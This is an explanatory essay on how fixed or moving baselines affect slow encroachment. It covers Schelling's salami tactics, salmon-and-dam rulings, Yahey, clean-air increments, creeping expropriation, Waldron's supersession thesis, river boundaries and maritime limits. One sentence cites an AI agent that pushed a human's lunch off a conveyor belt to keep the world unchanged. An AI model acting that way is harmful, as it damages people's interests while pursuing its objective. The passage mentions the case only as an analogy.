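In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) describes how people exploit a moving starting point through salami tactics, or taking something slice by slice. His example is a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades about, then goes a little deeper. Before long, his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

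Governments do the same. They may test a border with a small intrusion and call it an accident if they meet resistance. If they meet none, they continue, and the intrusion becomes a precedent. *Salami Tactics* (2021) describes the method as repeated, limited faits accomplis, which gain ground while avoiding a larger war. Its examples include China's assertions of control in the South China Sea and Russia's seizures of territory in Georgia and Ukraine.

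Salami tactics work when each slice is worth less than the cost of defending it. Suppose each 10 cm strip is worth £100 to the owner of the plot, and a court case costs £1,000. If the owner can claim only the latest strip, suing is never worthwhile, and the neighbour can carry on for thirty years. If the owner can claim every strip taken since the start, the claim grows by £100 a year and first exceeds the cost of suing in year eleven. A neighbour who can work this out will stop after ten strips.

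The fixed baseline limits the neighbour's encroachment to 1 m instead of 3 m, though it doesn't prevent it altogether. This works even if the owner is no braver and lawsuits cost just as much, because the fixed baseline lets small claims add up until they are worth pursuing.

One objection is that a moving baseline can also remove the profit, if the neighbour is fined for every new strip. The stepwise penalties for AI agents work this way. If a strip were worth £100 to the neighbour and he were always caught, a fine of just over £100 would be enough. If he were caught only one year in five, the fine would have to exceed £500. With a moving baseline, he permanently keeps any strip that nobody notices in its first year, whereas with a fixed baseline, anyone with the original survey can discover it later.

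### When does a fixed baseline deter?

The neighbour will ignore the original boundary if he doesn't believe that anyone will enforce it. In the £1,000 example, he has reason to believe it, because suing eventually pays. But enforcement can also get more expensive as the encroachment grows. Write v for the value of each strip to the owner, C for the basic cost of enforcement and c for the extra cost that each strip adds. After n strips, enforcement pays if:

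vn > C + cn

If c is less than v, this happens once n exceeds C / (v − c). Suppose the neighbour plants trees on the land he takes, and removing them adds £50 a strip. The owner then has no reason to sue until year 21. If the trees add £100 a strip or more, the claim is never worth more than it costs. A neighbour who understands this will plant trees, and the fixed baseline will not deter him.

Schelling gives a reason to expect that resisting encroachment gets harder once the other side has advanced. He distinguishes deterrence, which means stopping someone from starting something, from "compellence", which means making them do something. To deter an advance, a defender can set up a tripwire and wait. After an advance, the defender has to make the next move. Retreating is also more humiliating than never having advanced. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, the Soviet Union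 couldn't claim that it had been about to remove its missiles anyway.

An original boundary can make compellence easier by specifying how far the other side must withdraw. Schelling notes that "Stop where you are" is a simple demand, but "Go back" raises the question of how far. The boundary also helps the defender promise to demand nothing more after the withdrawal. Without such a promise, the other side gains little by complying.

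A defender also needs a response proportionate to a small step. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes how the United States relied on the threat of nuclear war to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Salami tactics can erode such a threat because each step is too small to trigger it. A clear boundary wouldn't help much if the only way to defend it were a nuclear war over a few metres of road.

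Slow pressure can work better. In 1945, French forces occupied part of northern Italy and planned to annex it as a "minor frontier adjustment". When arguments failed, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The French depended on those supplies, so they withdrew. Truman had a definite line for them to withdraw behind and a way to apply pressure that was unlikely to start a fight, and few defenders have both.

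Schelling also suggests reacting unpredictably from time to time, like an occasional booby trap. Suppose the neighbour moves the hedge by one strip every year, and the owner responds at random, in one year out of ten on average. After thirty years, the neighbour can expect to hold 27 strips if each response recovers only that year's strip, but between eight and nine if each response puts the hedge back on the original line. Occasional enforcement therefore limits encroachment much more with a fixed baseline.

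A defender who doesn't respond may also move the baseline to avoid embarrassment. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall, the United States wasn't committed enough to use force. Schelling writes that Americans then had to argue that they had lost nothing rightfully theirs.

### Which of the arguments needs the past?

Suppose the village has never had a rule about hedges and adopts one in year thirty, when the plot is 16 m wide.

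If the village cares only about how much land people end up with, it can set a floor and ignore the old survey.

If only incentives matter, one option is to fix the baseline permanently at today's 16 m, so that every later encroachment counts. But the neighbour has just kept 3 m and may expect the baseline to be reset again in thirty years. Schelling makes a similar point by imagining that the United States lets the Soviet Union take California and then fights over Texas. The Soviets could complain of a broken promise, because by giving up California the United States had practically told them that they could have Texas.

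The timing of the announcement also matters. If the village announces in year twenty-nine that it will use each plot's width in year thirty as the baseline, the neighbour has a year to take as much as he can. A baseline from shortly before the announcement would avoid this rush without going back thirty years.

Only the argument from entitlement requires the village to go back to the beginning, and only for things people hold because of their history. The neighbour owes the owner 3 m because he took 3 m. The right baseline for this claim is the no-action case, 19 m. To work that out, the village needs the old survey and evidence of what the stream did in year five.

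## How have courts and regulators fixed the starting point?

The village can work out what the neighbour took because it still has the old survey. Courts and regulators often have much poorer records, and may not be legally allowed to start from the oldest ones. They have chosen quite different starting points for endangered fish, treaty rights, clean air and foreign-owned businesses.

### Salmon and dams

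Young salmon and steelhead, a related fish, swim down the Columbia and Snake rivers in the north-western United States to reach the sea. On the way they pass a series of federal dams, and a great many die. The government lists thirteen of the area's salmon and steelhead species as threatened or endangered.

Under the Endangered Species Act, a federal agency must make sure its actions aren't likely to jeopardise a listed species. The agencies that run the dams therefore have to consult the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), which writes a "biological opinion" on their plans. In 2000, NMFS concluded that the planned operation of the dams would jeopardise eight species. In 2004, it concluded that the latest plan would jeopardise none, although it didn't point to any improvement in the fish's condition.

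NMFS had changed the baseline to a hypothetical "reference operation", which was supposed to be the best possible way to run the existing dams for the fish, and asked whether the real plan was appreciably worse. It also decided that the agencies had no choice about much of what the dams did for irrigation, flood control and power, so it did not count the harm from those operations as an effect of the plan. The National Wildlife Federation and other groups sued because they wanted NMFS to add the effects of running the dams to the harm the fish had already suffered, and to judge the total.

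The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with the challengers in *National Wildlife Federation v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2008). Suppose a salmon run will die out unless at least 50 of every 100 young fish get past the dams. Now 52 do, and a new plan would reduce this to 49. That takes the run below the number it needs, even though a loss of three fish may look modest on its own. If the Fisheries Service approves the plan, the next comparison starts from 49. The judges called such a decline a "slow slide into oblivion" and said that the Endangered Species Act was meant to prevent it.

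NMFS objected that this would make agencies responsible for harm they hadn't caused, and would block every federal action once a species was in danger. The judges replied that an agency jeopardises a species only by making its position worse. If 48 fish were already getting past the dams, a plan that lowered the number to 47 could not go ahead, but one that raised it to 49 could, even though 49 is still too few.

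The baseline included the dams, so nobody had to compare the present with an undammed river. It excluded the way the agencies ran the dams, because Congress had set broad goals such as flood control and left the agencies to choose how to meet them.

The court's test is therefore closer to a floor than to a fixed baseline. NMFS must start from the present, damaged state and use biological evidence to consider what the fish need to survive and recover. The judges held that NMFS couldn't dismiss significant habitat damage without knowing roughly how many fish had to survive the journey for the species to recover.

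The judges also rejected a fixed baseline. As an alternative, NMFS had compared the habitat with its condition when the government listed each species, and found no problem with the plan. The judges said the Act is meant to improve an endangered species' condition over time, so a comparison with a remote date didn't serve that purpose. A listing date is a particularly poor choice because the government lists a species only when it is already in trouble. Fixing the baseline there would let an agency undo any recovery since listing.

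The timing of gains and losses also mattered. NMFS expected the plan to damage the migration route of one group of Snake River salmon for five years, but accepted this because it expected better conditions from the sixth year. Salmon have short life cycles, so a weakened run might not survive until the improvements arrive. The judges also found no binding commitment to make the improvements.

The judgment didn't immediately help the fish. According to CRITFC (2008), the fisheries commission of the Columbia River tribes, the District Court had sent the 2004 opinion back to NMFS for a year but left it in effect during that time. If NMFS couldn't find a plan that avoided jeopardy, it had to tell the court what else might be necessary, including breaching dams. The dispute was still going in May 2016, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon (2016) ruled on another challenge to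 the dams' operation, under a case number from 2001.

### The US "environmental baseline" today

The regulation that the Ninth Circuit applied defined the environmental baseline as including the effects of all past and present human activity in the area and the expected effects of federal projects that had already completed consultation. This is a moving baseline, so the protection comes from the duty to consider a new project's effects together with that baseline.

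The Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, which write these rules, revised them in 2019 and 2024. Both versions include harm from existing federal facilities in the baseline if the agency running them has no discretion to change it. The dispute in the dam case over how much discretion an agency has therefore still matters.

In November 2025, the two agencies proposed returning to the 2019 definition. The law firm Nossaman LLP expects this to help them separate a project's effects from everything else that affects a species (*ESA Regulations*, 2025). Nossaman represented home builders in the dam case, and its clients would benefit if less harm were attributed to them. But the separation is also necessary for assigning responsibility, and it becomes dangerous only if the agencies then judge the project's share alone, as NMFS did in 2004.

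In July 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service (FWS) and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) published a rule removing their definition of "harm" to wildlife, which had included serious damage to habitat. The National Law Review's *FWS and NMFS Finalize Rescission of ESA “Harm” Definition* (2026) explains that federal agencies must still consult and avoid jeopardizing protected species.

### Treaty rights and thousands of small disturbances

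The Blueberry River First Nations are an Indigenous people in north-eastern British Columbia, Canada. Devlin and Eidse-Rempel explain in *Case Brief* that Blueberry's ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, a year after it was first signed. The treaty protects their rights to hunt, trap and fish, and protects their way of life from forced interference.

Over the following decades, the Province allowed forestry, oil and gas wells, hydroelectric projects and farming in the area. *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* (Giltrow, 2022) reports that Blueberry warned the government about the combined effect for more than twenty years. Giltrow was one of Blueberry's lawyers, so this is one side's account.

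Blueberry challenged the total effect of the permits, measured against what the treaty had promised. The Province argued that the treaty let it take up land for development, and that it would infringe the treaty only if no meaningful right to hunt, trap or fish remained.

Suppose Blueberry's members could hunt in 100 valleys in 1900, each new permit spoils one, and 30 are left. The Province's test sets a very low minimum, and 30 valleys might satisfy it. Compared with 1900, 70% of the hunting grounds are gone.

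In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia found for Blueberry River First Nations. She concluded that cumulative effects had "significantly diminished" members' ability to exercise their rights as part of their way of life (quoted in Olszynski, 2023, *Counting Straws*). This standard doesn't require the land to stay as it was in 1900, because the treaty allowed some development. It sets the limit somewhere between a small loss and a nearly total one, without a numerical threshold.

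The judge used numbers to assess the damage. West Coast Environmental Law (2021) quotes her finding that 73% to 85% of the area Blueberry claimed was within 250 m of an industrial disturbance, and 84% to 91% was within 500 m. She considered this far from what the parties had agreed to in the treaty.

The 85% figure is the share of land near industrial disturbance, not the share that industry had cleared. Suppose parallel roads, each 10 m wide, cross a forest every 500 m. Every tree is then within 250 m of a road, but the roads cover only 2% of the forest. Distance may still be the better measure for hunting, if animals avoid roads and people hunt where it is quiet. It becomes less useful for judging the next permit, because a new well beside an existing road hardly changes the percentage. Marine heatwave researchers have the same saturation problem with a fixed baseline.

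### What the court ordered

Justice Burke declared that the Province had breached the treaty and could not go on authorising activities that added to the breach. She suspended this prohibition for six months so the two sides could negotiate. According to Hamilton and Ettinger (2021), in *Blueberry River First Nation and the Piecemeal Infringement of Treaty 8*, the negotiations were meant to produce regulatory mechanisms to manage the combined impact of development. The court found the total loss too large but left the parties to work out how much more development the land could take and how much damage to repair.

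The Province did not appeal, according to a commentary quoted on vLex's *Yahey v. British Columbia* page, and later reached an arrangement with Blueberry. *Regulation and Litigation of Cumulative Effects Post-Yahey* says it is not yet clear how well the arrangement works. Other Indigenous groups have brought nearly identical claims, including one in Alberta in 2022. These groups may find it hard to win if development in their territories is less dense or the records are worse.

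### A budget for air pollution

The "prevention of significant deterioration" programme under the US Clean Air Act protects places where the air is cleaner than national standards require. Garrett and Winner (1992), in *Chapter 5. Prevention of Significant Deterioration*, trace it to a lawsuit by the environmental group Sierra Club. Without the programme, companies could pollute clean air until it barely met the standards.

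Regulators start with a baseline concentration, the amount of a pollutant in an area's air on a particular date. Pollution may then rise by a fixed allowance, called an increment, which all later projects share. The U.S. Code's *Increments and ceilings* gives these allowances for sulphur dioxide, in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³):

| Type of area | Annual average | Highest 24 hours | Highest 3 hours |
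| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class I, including large national parks | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| Class II | 20 | 91 | 512 |
| Class III | 40 | 182 | 700 |

Projects may exceed the 24-hour and 3-hour allowances during one period a year. The total concentration can't exceed the national standard, even if some of the allowance is left.

Suppose a Class II area has a baseline of 12 µg/m³ as an annual average. The allowance is 20, so the concentration may rise to 32. Companies apply one after another to build four plants that affect the same spot:

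| Plant | Increase (µg/m³) | Total increase if built | Allowance left | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 8 | 12 | allowed |
| B | 7 | 15 | 5 | allowed |
| C | 4 | 19 | 1 | allowed |
| D | 3 | 22 | none | refused |

Plant D pollutes less than the others, so a step limit that allowed A would also allow D. But D would exceed the budget, because the earlier increases still count. If A reduced its pollution by 2 µg/m³, there would be exactly enough room for D, so D's owners might pay A to do so. In a Class I area, regulators would refuse all four plants, even if each were the first to apply.

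### How an area gets its baseline date

The baseline date depends partly on when someone first wants to build a large plant. For sulphur dioxide, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality* (2011) sets it in these steps:

1. Pollution from major sources, such as large power stations, counts against the allowance if their construction began after 6 January 1975.
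2. The first complete permit application for a major source after 7 August 1977 sets the baseline date for the surrounding area.
3. From that date, increases from small sources count as well.

Small sources can therefore add pollution before the first permit application without using any of the allowance. Suppose two counties both start with 12 µg/m³ and the allowance is 20. In one, a company applies to build a power station in 1978, so the limit is 32. In the other, nobody applies until 1998, by which time new homes and workshops have added 5 µg/m³, so the baseline is 17 and the limit is 37. For small sources, the baseline moves until someone applies for a permit and stays fixed afterwards.

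In *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, Stensvaag (2005) examines how haphazardly the Act's programme for preventing significant deterioration sets baseline dates. In the second part of the article, Stensvaag argues that officials run the programme to allow as much industrial growth as possible and avoid establishing what the baseline concentrations were.

They can do this because a regulator can add 8, 7 and 4 without knowing that the baseline was 12. But the plants' contributions are usually estimates from computer models. If the real increases add up to 26 instead of 19, someone who knows the baseline can measure the air, find 38 µg/m³ and see that the area is over its limit of 32. Without a baseline, the measurement of 38 doesn't show how much the plants added.

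Politicians can also loosen the pollution budget. A state's governor can, with federal agreement, exclude some increases from the count, such as dust from temporary construction or pollution from new sources abroad. States can also move some areas from Class II to Class III, which doubles the annual sulphur dioxide allowance. Reclassification needs the approval of the governor and of local governments representing most of the residents, and many parks and nature reserves are not eligible. Under these conditions, accepting more pollution at least requires an open decision.

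### Taking a business piece by piece

International law allows a government to expropriate, or take, a foreign-owned business if it does so for a public purpose, without discrimination, and pays compensation. Many bilateral investment treaties set out these rules. They typically require the government to pay what the business was worth immediately before the taking happened or became known, whichever was earlier.

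This works well if the government announces the taking in a decree. In a creeping expropriation, officials make the business worthless through a series of measures, many of which look minor or even lawful. *Indirect Expropriation and Its Valuation in the BIT Generation* (Reisman and Sloane, 2004) describes an Italian company that made plastic bottles in the Congo. The government fixed prices below the agreed level, didn't provide the financing it had guaranteed and let in competing imports. Eventually soldiers occupied the company's headquarters and the Italians left. The government insisted they could come back for their share at any time, but the arbitration tribunal found that the government's acts and omissions together amounted to expropriation.

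A tribunal then has to decide when the taking happened. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which dealt with claims arising from Iran's 1979 revolution, chose the day the interference became more or less irreversible. Reisman and Sloane think this can be a reasonable date for deciding whether a taking occurred, but a bad one for valuing the property.

Suppose a business is worth $100 million. Price controls reduce this to $80 million, a new tax to $60 million, the loss of a licence to $40 million and an intrusive government supervisor to $20 million. The government then seizes what is left. If a tribunal values the business just before the seizure, the government pays $20 million instead of the $100 million it would have paid for seizing the business at the start. A government that wants the business therefore has a reason to take it in stages.

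The late date also penalises owners for patience. Over several years, Liberia repeatedly took back parts of a French-owned company's forest concession and gave some of the land to companies run by "good friends" of officials. The company kept asking senior officials for a remedy before it went to arbitration. If each delay lowers the compensation, owners have a reason to sue at the first sign of trouble, when a tribunal might consider the claim premature.

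### Separating the two dates

Reisman and Sloane propose two dates. The "moment of expropriation" is when the measures add up to a taking, which determines whether the government is liable. The tribunal values the property as of the "moment of valuation", which can be earlier. In the example, the government becomes liable when it seizes the business, or perhaps when it appoints the supervisor, but the tribunal could still value the business at $100 million.

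Reisman and Sloane don't always recommend valuing the business on the date of the first measure. Suppose the owner puts another $15 million into the business after the price controls, hoping to save it. A valuation from before the price controls leaves out that money. In a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów in Poland, an international court held that compensation should, as far as possible, restore the situation that would have existed without the illegal act. Reisman and Sloane propose that tribunals choose the valuation date that comes closest to achieving this, instead of following a fixed rule.

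The Chorzów principle is a no-action baseline. If falling world prices would have left the business worth only $70 million even without the government's measures, valuing it at $100 million makes the government pay for a loss the market caused. An early valuation date is a good substitute for the no-action case only if little else has changed.

Under customary law, tribunals must ignore any fall in value that a government's wrongful acts have caused. This rule may not help with creeping expropriation because, as Reisman and Sloane point out, the individual measures may not look wrongful. Among other measures, the Congolese government failed to call enough board meetings, which nobody would consider expropriation by itself.

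A harder problem is that governments have to be able to regulate. Reisman and Sloane quote a tribunal in a case against Mexico as saying that reasonable regulation would be impossible if every business that lost money from it could claim compensation. If the new tax in the example was an ordinary tax that every company paid, the government arguably shouldn't have to compensate the owner for the $20 million it cost. But if the valuation date is early, compensation could include that loss unless the tribunal subtracts it.

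When Reisman and Sloane wrote, no tribunal had expressly adopted their approach. Their best precedent was a case in which the Iran–United States tribunal treated the taking of an oil company's contract rights as complete on one date but valued them as of an earlier date. The case offers limited support, because the tribunal seems to have thought the real taking happened on the earlier date.

Tribunals can also value property at a date later than the taking. Aceris Law, a law firm, quotes a decision in favour of the oil company ConocoPhillips that set the valuation at the date of the award, after the state had failed to negotiate compensation in good faith. If a business has risen in value since the government took it, a later date gives the increase to the former owner. The date that best removes a government's profit therefore depends on whether the value has fallen or risen.

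### What each method costs

| Method | What someone has to prove | What happens to new projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Historical condition, as in the treaty case | What people could do then, what they can do now and why it changed | They may all have to stop once the total loss is too large |
| Budget, as for air pollution | The baseline date and the increase from each project since | They can go ahead until the allowance runs out |
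| Valuation date, as in investment law | What the property was worth at an earlier date and which losses the government caused | They can go ahead if the government pays |

The treaty case needed the most evidence. The trial took 160 days, and the lawyers had to reconstruct more than a century of change. Few communities can afford such a trial. The Province had also issued the permits long before the court ruled, so the order to stop would have affected companies that still needed permits rather than those whose earlier projects had done most of the damage.

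A budget spreads the work of estimating effects over time, because each applicant estimates only the effect of its own project. Companies also know in advance how much of the budget is left. But the budget goes to whoever applies first, even if a later project is more useful. Plant D, for example, might employ ten times as many people as plant A. Letting D pay A to pollute less reduces this problem, provided A agrees.

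The size of the budget also matters, because setting it too low blocks useful projects for little benefit and setting it too high allows serious damage. In the treaty case, the judge could decide that the loss was excessive without first choosing an exact limit, but companies still didn't know which projects the Province could approve.

A valuation date doesn't prohibit anything, so it directly blocks the least development. It can still do harm indirectly, because governments may avoid sensible regulation if they fear that a tribunal will later count it as the first step of a taking. Compensation also works only where money can make up for the loss. An investor who receives the full value of a bottling company can buy another business, but the Blueberry River First Nations can't buy another hunting territory with the same history, and no payment will bring back an extinct salmon run.

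## When should the baseline be allowed to move?

A baseline that was right when a court fixed it can become wrong over time. Suppose nobody challenges the neighbour, and a century later the back rooms of six houses stand on the 3 m strip he took. The people living there have never moved a hedge. Restoring the original boundary would mean knocking down part of their homes for the sake of someone whose great-grandmother owned the plot. A village that insisted on this would make the same mistake as the AI agent that pushed a human's lunch off a conveyor belt to keep the world as it was.

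### Waldron's waterholes

In a 1992 article, "Superseding Historic Injustice", the philosopher Jeremy Waldron made the best-known case for letting old claims lapse. He considers an injustice superseded when circumstances change so much that its continuing effect becomes just, a definition Christie quotes in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*.

*Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* (Waldron, 2004) explains the idea with groups of people on a dry plain. Each group has its own waterhole, and there are enough for everyone. Group F then forces its way into group G's waterhole and insists on sharing it, without letting G use F's. Later, every waterhole in that part of the plain dries up except G's.

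Suppose G's waterhole gives 400 litres a day, and each group has 40 people who need at least 5 litres each. When F first takes 200 litres a day, it has plenty of water at home, so it is robbing G. After the drought, F's people need those 200 litres to stay alive, and G can survive on the other 200. If F had stayed at home until the drought, G would have had to let it in. Waldron concludes that F is now entitled to the share it originally stole.

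The argument has this structure:

1. Whether a group holds something justly depends partly on circumstances, such as how scarce it is and who else needs it.
2. This applies to holdings that began with a wrong as well as to those that began rightfully.
3. Circumstances sometimes change enough to alter the answer.
4. So a group can come to hold justly what it took unjustly.

The first premise is hard to reject, because anyone who does has to accept that G could let its neighbours die of thirst because G found the waterhole first. The second is easier to dispute, since many people would say that robbers deserve less than others in need. Waldron grants this for the sake of argument and turns to F's small children, who took nothing and would die on the walk to the next waterhole.

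In that version of the story, F's people could have reached water in the west if they had stayed home, so their own invasion has stranded them. Waldron thinks G must share with them anyway, at least until they can practicably move. G's old claim to exclude them might therefore revive when the rain returns.

What is just depends on circumstances, not on how many years have passed. A drought can change it in one season, but a theft can stay unjust for centuries if nothing relevant changes. Waldron adds that later changes can also make an injustice worse. If the owner's family doubled in size, for example, it would need the missing 3 m more than before.

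### From waterholes to New Zealand

Waldron developed the argument with his own country, New Zealand, in mind. The Waitangi Tribunal, set up there in 1975 to examine Maori grievances, found that the British Crown had acted unconscionably in acquiring most of the South Island. The Crown paid the Ngai Tahu tribe just over £14,750 for 34 million acres, about a tenth of an old penny per acre. It left the tribe 35,000 acres, about one acre for every thousand it took.

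Waldron accepts that a wrong was done, but he finds it incredible that justice could require the same distribution now as in 1840. New Zealand has about twenty times as many people as it did then, most of them in cities, and many have both Maori and European ancestors. Farming and technology have transformed what the land can produce. He accepts that descendants of the victims may be due apologies and at least symbolic compensation, but he rejects reversion, in which land and authority return to the original holders, who then set the terms for everyone else.

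The waterhole case is much stronger than this one, because in the drought G's neighbours must share a waterhole or die. Population growth doesn't make every acre necessary for survival. If the Crown still owns an empty mountainside that it bought for a tenth of a penny an acre, it could return the land without putting anyone's life at risk. Patton makes a similar criticism in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, arguing that Waldron shows only that unjust distributions may become just in limited circumstances, and that it isn't clear whether the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions.

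Scholars also disagree about who decides which changes matter. Waldron himself wrote in 1992 that everything depends on which circumstances people take to be morally significant. Christie objects that when courts and philosophers in settler countries make that decision, they push aside Indigenous law and morality. A philosopher who treats land as a resource will think twenty times as many users is a decisive change, but someone who thinks a people belongs to a particular place may not.

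### Returning the land or paying for it

Harrison (2021) argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that changed circumstances may cancel a claim to restitution without cancelling a claim to reparation. Restitution means returning the thing itself, as when a thief returns a stolen car. Reparation is broader and covers whatever the wrongdoer owes the victim for the harm, which may include money and an honest admission of fault.

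Once the drought begins, F's people can't give back the water without dying, so G has no claim to restitution. They still robbed G for all the years when they had water of their own. They may be unable to compensate G for that during the drought, but they could apologize without giving up any water, and they could pay later.

This distinction would let the village leave the six houses standing. Suppose the neighbour is still alive, and each of the thirty strips is worth £100 and would have grown £5 of vegetables a year. By the end of year thirty, the owner has lost £3,000 of land. The first strip has been missing for twenty-nine years, the second for twenty-eight, and so on, which adds up to 435 years of lost vegetables, worth £2,175. The neighbour could keep the land and pay £5,175. The village would move the boundary to the new line but still calculate the debt from the old one.

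Reparation is harder if the neighbour is dead. Harrison holds that it has to come from the wrongdoer, and that compensation from an innocent third party doesn't settle the claim. A government or a tribe can outlive the people who acted for it, so a wrongdoer's death is less of an obstacle to claims against the Crown than to claims against the people in the six houses.

In a 2022 reply to critics, Waldron accepted that supersession can be a matter of degree and that it doesn't cancel compensation for the original wrong. These concessions bring him closer to Harrison. They also make the case for moving the baseline more plausible, because people can accept a new boundary without pretending that nobody took anything.

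### Waiting out the victims

The most common objection to Waldron's view is that it rewards anyone who can hold on to stolen land for long enough. In the 2004 paper, he tests this objection on Israeli settlements in the territories occupied since 1967. He thinks they were founded unjustly, and notes that some settlers hope, and some opponents fear, that they will become legitimate once they are well established.

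He replies that nobody can count on supersession, because the necessary changes may never come. He also argues that people should stop or reverse an unjust action now, even if its results might be acceptable in fifty years. That prospect may even make acting more urgent, because it adds to the victims' despair.

These replies concern what bystanders ought to do. They don't remove the neighbour's incentive if he expects the bystanders to do nothing, and after getting away with it for twenty-nine years, he may well expect that.

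In his last reply, Waldron supposes that refusing to recognise supersession would deter future thefts. G would then be driving F's children away from the water to discourage other robbers. He compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter criminals, and says that if justice creates a bad incentive here, we have to accept it.

That seems right when lives are at stake, but less convincing for the hedge, where the village could require payment. If the neighbour owes the full £5,175 and the land is worth no more to him than to the owner, he gains nothing by waiting. But if each strip is worth £300 to him, he still profits by forcing a sale that the owner might have refused. The village could add a penalty, or order him to return any part of the strip he can without hurting anyone else.

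It also matters who caused the change. A neighbour can build a shed on the strip and then complain about the cost of moving it, whereas no group can arrange a drought. Waldron allows that changes produced by the injustice itself may count, but his reason is the innocent children, which doesn't apply to a shed. A village could therefore ignore what the neighbour built for himself and still protect families who later bought the houses in good faith.

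### Inherited distributions

The 20 m plot may itself have been taken from others, for instance if a landlord fenced off common land two centuries ago and sold it in strips to his friends.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem in a 1987 article, "Lochner's Legacy". In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court had struck down a state law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day and sixty a week. According to *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (Bernstein 2003), Sunstein thought the Justices' main error was their choice of baseline, whereas critics usually accuse them of overriding the legislature. In his view, the Justices saw the market that existed under the common law, the judge-made rules of property and contract, as part of nature and judged state action against it, so laws that redistributed anything looked unconstitutional.

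Suppose a baker works 70 hours a week because one man owns the only bakery in town. A 60-hour limit takes ten hours of labour a week from the employer if this arrangement is the baseline. But the employer's bargaining power also comes from law, including the laws that stop the baker from using the ovens without permission. If the legislature had set the limit before the bakery opened, the employer would never have had those ten hours.

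Bernstein notes that scholars still disagree about what the Court's error was, but the argument about baselines doesn't depend on what the Justices were thinking. Every distribution of property results partly from past legal decisions, so none is neutral simply because it came first.

Someone who moves the baseline to the present is also choosing whose holdings to protect. Sunstein's point therefore weakens the automatic preference for the past but doesn't justify one for the present, so whoever picks a date has to give a reason for it. If the village thinks 20 m plots are unfair to people with 11 m, it can redistribute land openly, but that wouldn't entitle one neighbour to take 3 m for himself.

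### When a river moves

The owner's plot has a stream on its west side, and many properties and countries have a river as their boundary. When a river moves, courts must decide whether the boundary moves too. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the usual rule in *Nebraska v. Iowa* (1892). If a river shifts gradually as it deposits soil on one bank (accretion), the boundary moves with it. If the river suddenly leaves its bed and cuts a new channel (avulsion), the boundary stays in the middle of the old channel.

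Nebraska and Iowa disagreed about the Missouri River, which had changed course in 1877 by cutting through the neck of a bend between Omaha and Council Bluffs. The U.S. Supreme Court classed this as avulsion, and a piece of Iowa has been on the Nebraska side of the river ever since. The Court's *Missouri v. Nebraska* (1904) confirms that the same principles apply to private land, states and nations.

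This looks backwards to someone worried about cumulative encroachment, because the law undoes a sudden loss but accepts a gradual one, even though a river that moves 2 m a year will take 200 m in a century. In the 1892 case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted writers on international law who concluded that one side loses the land that the water invades imperceptibly, and the other side may keep what it gains.

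One reason for the rule is that after a century of small shifts, nobody may be able to prove where the bank used to be, whereas an abandoned channel remains visible for a long time. Another is that a farmer who bought land on a river wants to keep access to it, and a fixed line would soon leave a strip of someone else's land between the farm and the water. Avulsion also cuts owners off from the water, but moving the boundary would transfer whole fields or houses overnight.

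The traditional justification is that an owner who may lose soil to the river, and can't recover what is lost, should in fairness keep any soil gained. This argument is good when nobody knows which way the river will move, but weaker at a bend, where the current wears away the outer bank year after year and the owner opposite keeps gaining.

The neighbour's hedge fails both tests because he moves it in only one direction and chooses that direction himself. The accretion rule makes sense as long as the stream moves naturally. If a landowner could tip rocks into the stream, push it 10 cm a year towards the other bank and claim the new ground, the rule would also allow encroachment.

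### Maritime limits and rising seas

In the law of the sea, "baseline" means the line along the coast, normally the low-water line, from which a country measures its maritime zones. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), a country can claim rights to fish and minerals up to 200 nautical miles from that line. If the sea rises and the coast retreats, the limits of its zones might retreat too. *Sea-Level Rise and Maritime Boundaries* examines the gaps UNCLOS leaves here, including whether countries have to revise their charts.

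A country could lose an enormous area of sea because of a small physical change. A single inhabited island, far from any other land, can have a zone of about 431,000 km², which is larger than Germany. UNCLOS gives a rock that can't support human habitation or economic life only a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, or about 1,550 km². If rising water turned the island into such a rock and the zone's limits moved accordingly, the country would lose more than 99% of the area.

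Many states now hold that the limits should stay where they are. The Pacific Islands Forum, a group of Pacific governments, declared this in 2021. Verfassungsblog reports that the Forum's secretariat, the Bahamas and Australia were among those that argued for stable baselines and outer limits in the proceedings that led to the International Court of Justice's climate opinion.

The ICJ's advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 concluded that UNCLOS doesn't oblige countries to update the charts or lists of co-ordinates that show their baselines and outer limits. The court took account of work by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* quotes the commission's study group as saying principles such as self-determination "should not be undermined by sea-level rise".

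This is narrower than a ruling that maritime limits are permanent, and advisory opinions aren't binding. A commentary from the University of Auckland suggests that customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, may need time to develop here. It also calls the Court minimalist on statehood. The Court said only that a state that loses one of its constituent elements, such as its territory, would not necessarily stop being a state.

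The reasons for moving a river boundary mostly don't apply to the sea. A low-lying island can lose land as the water rises, but it won't gain any. The old boundary is easy to prove because governments have charts and co-ordinates. The island countries also contributed very little to the emissions that are raising the sea, while some of the countries that could send fishing fleets into the abandoned waters contributed a great deal.

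Fixing the limits does disadvantage other countries, because waters that would have become open to everyone remain closed. But nobody has come to depend on fishing there yet, so governments can settle the question before anyone does. In Waldron's example, by contrast, F's children already depend on G's waterhole when he asks what justice requires.

A country that charted its coast in 2010 would still keep more than a similar country that first does so in 2050. The date of the first permit application similarly affects the limits in the clean-air programme.

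### Climate normals

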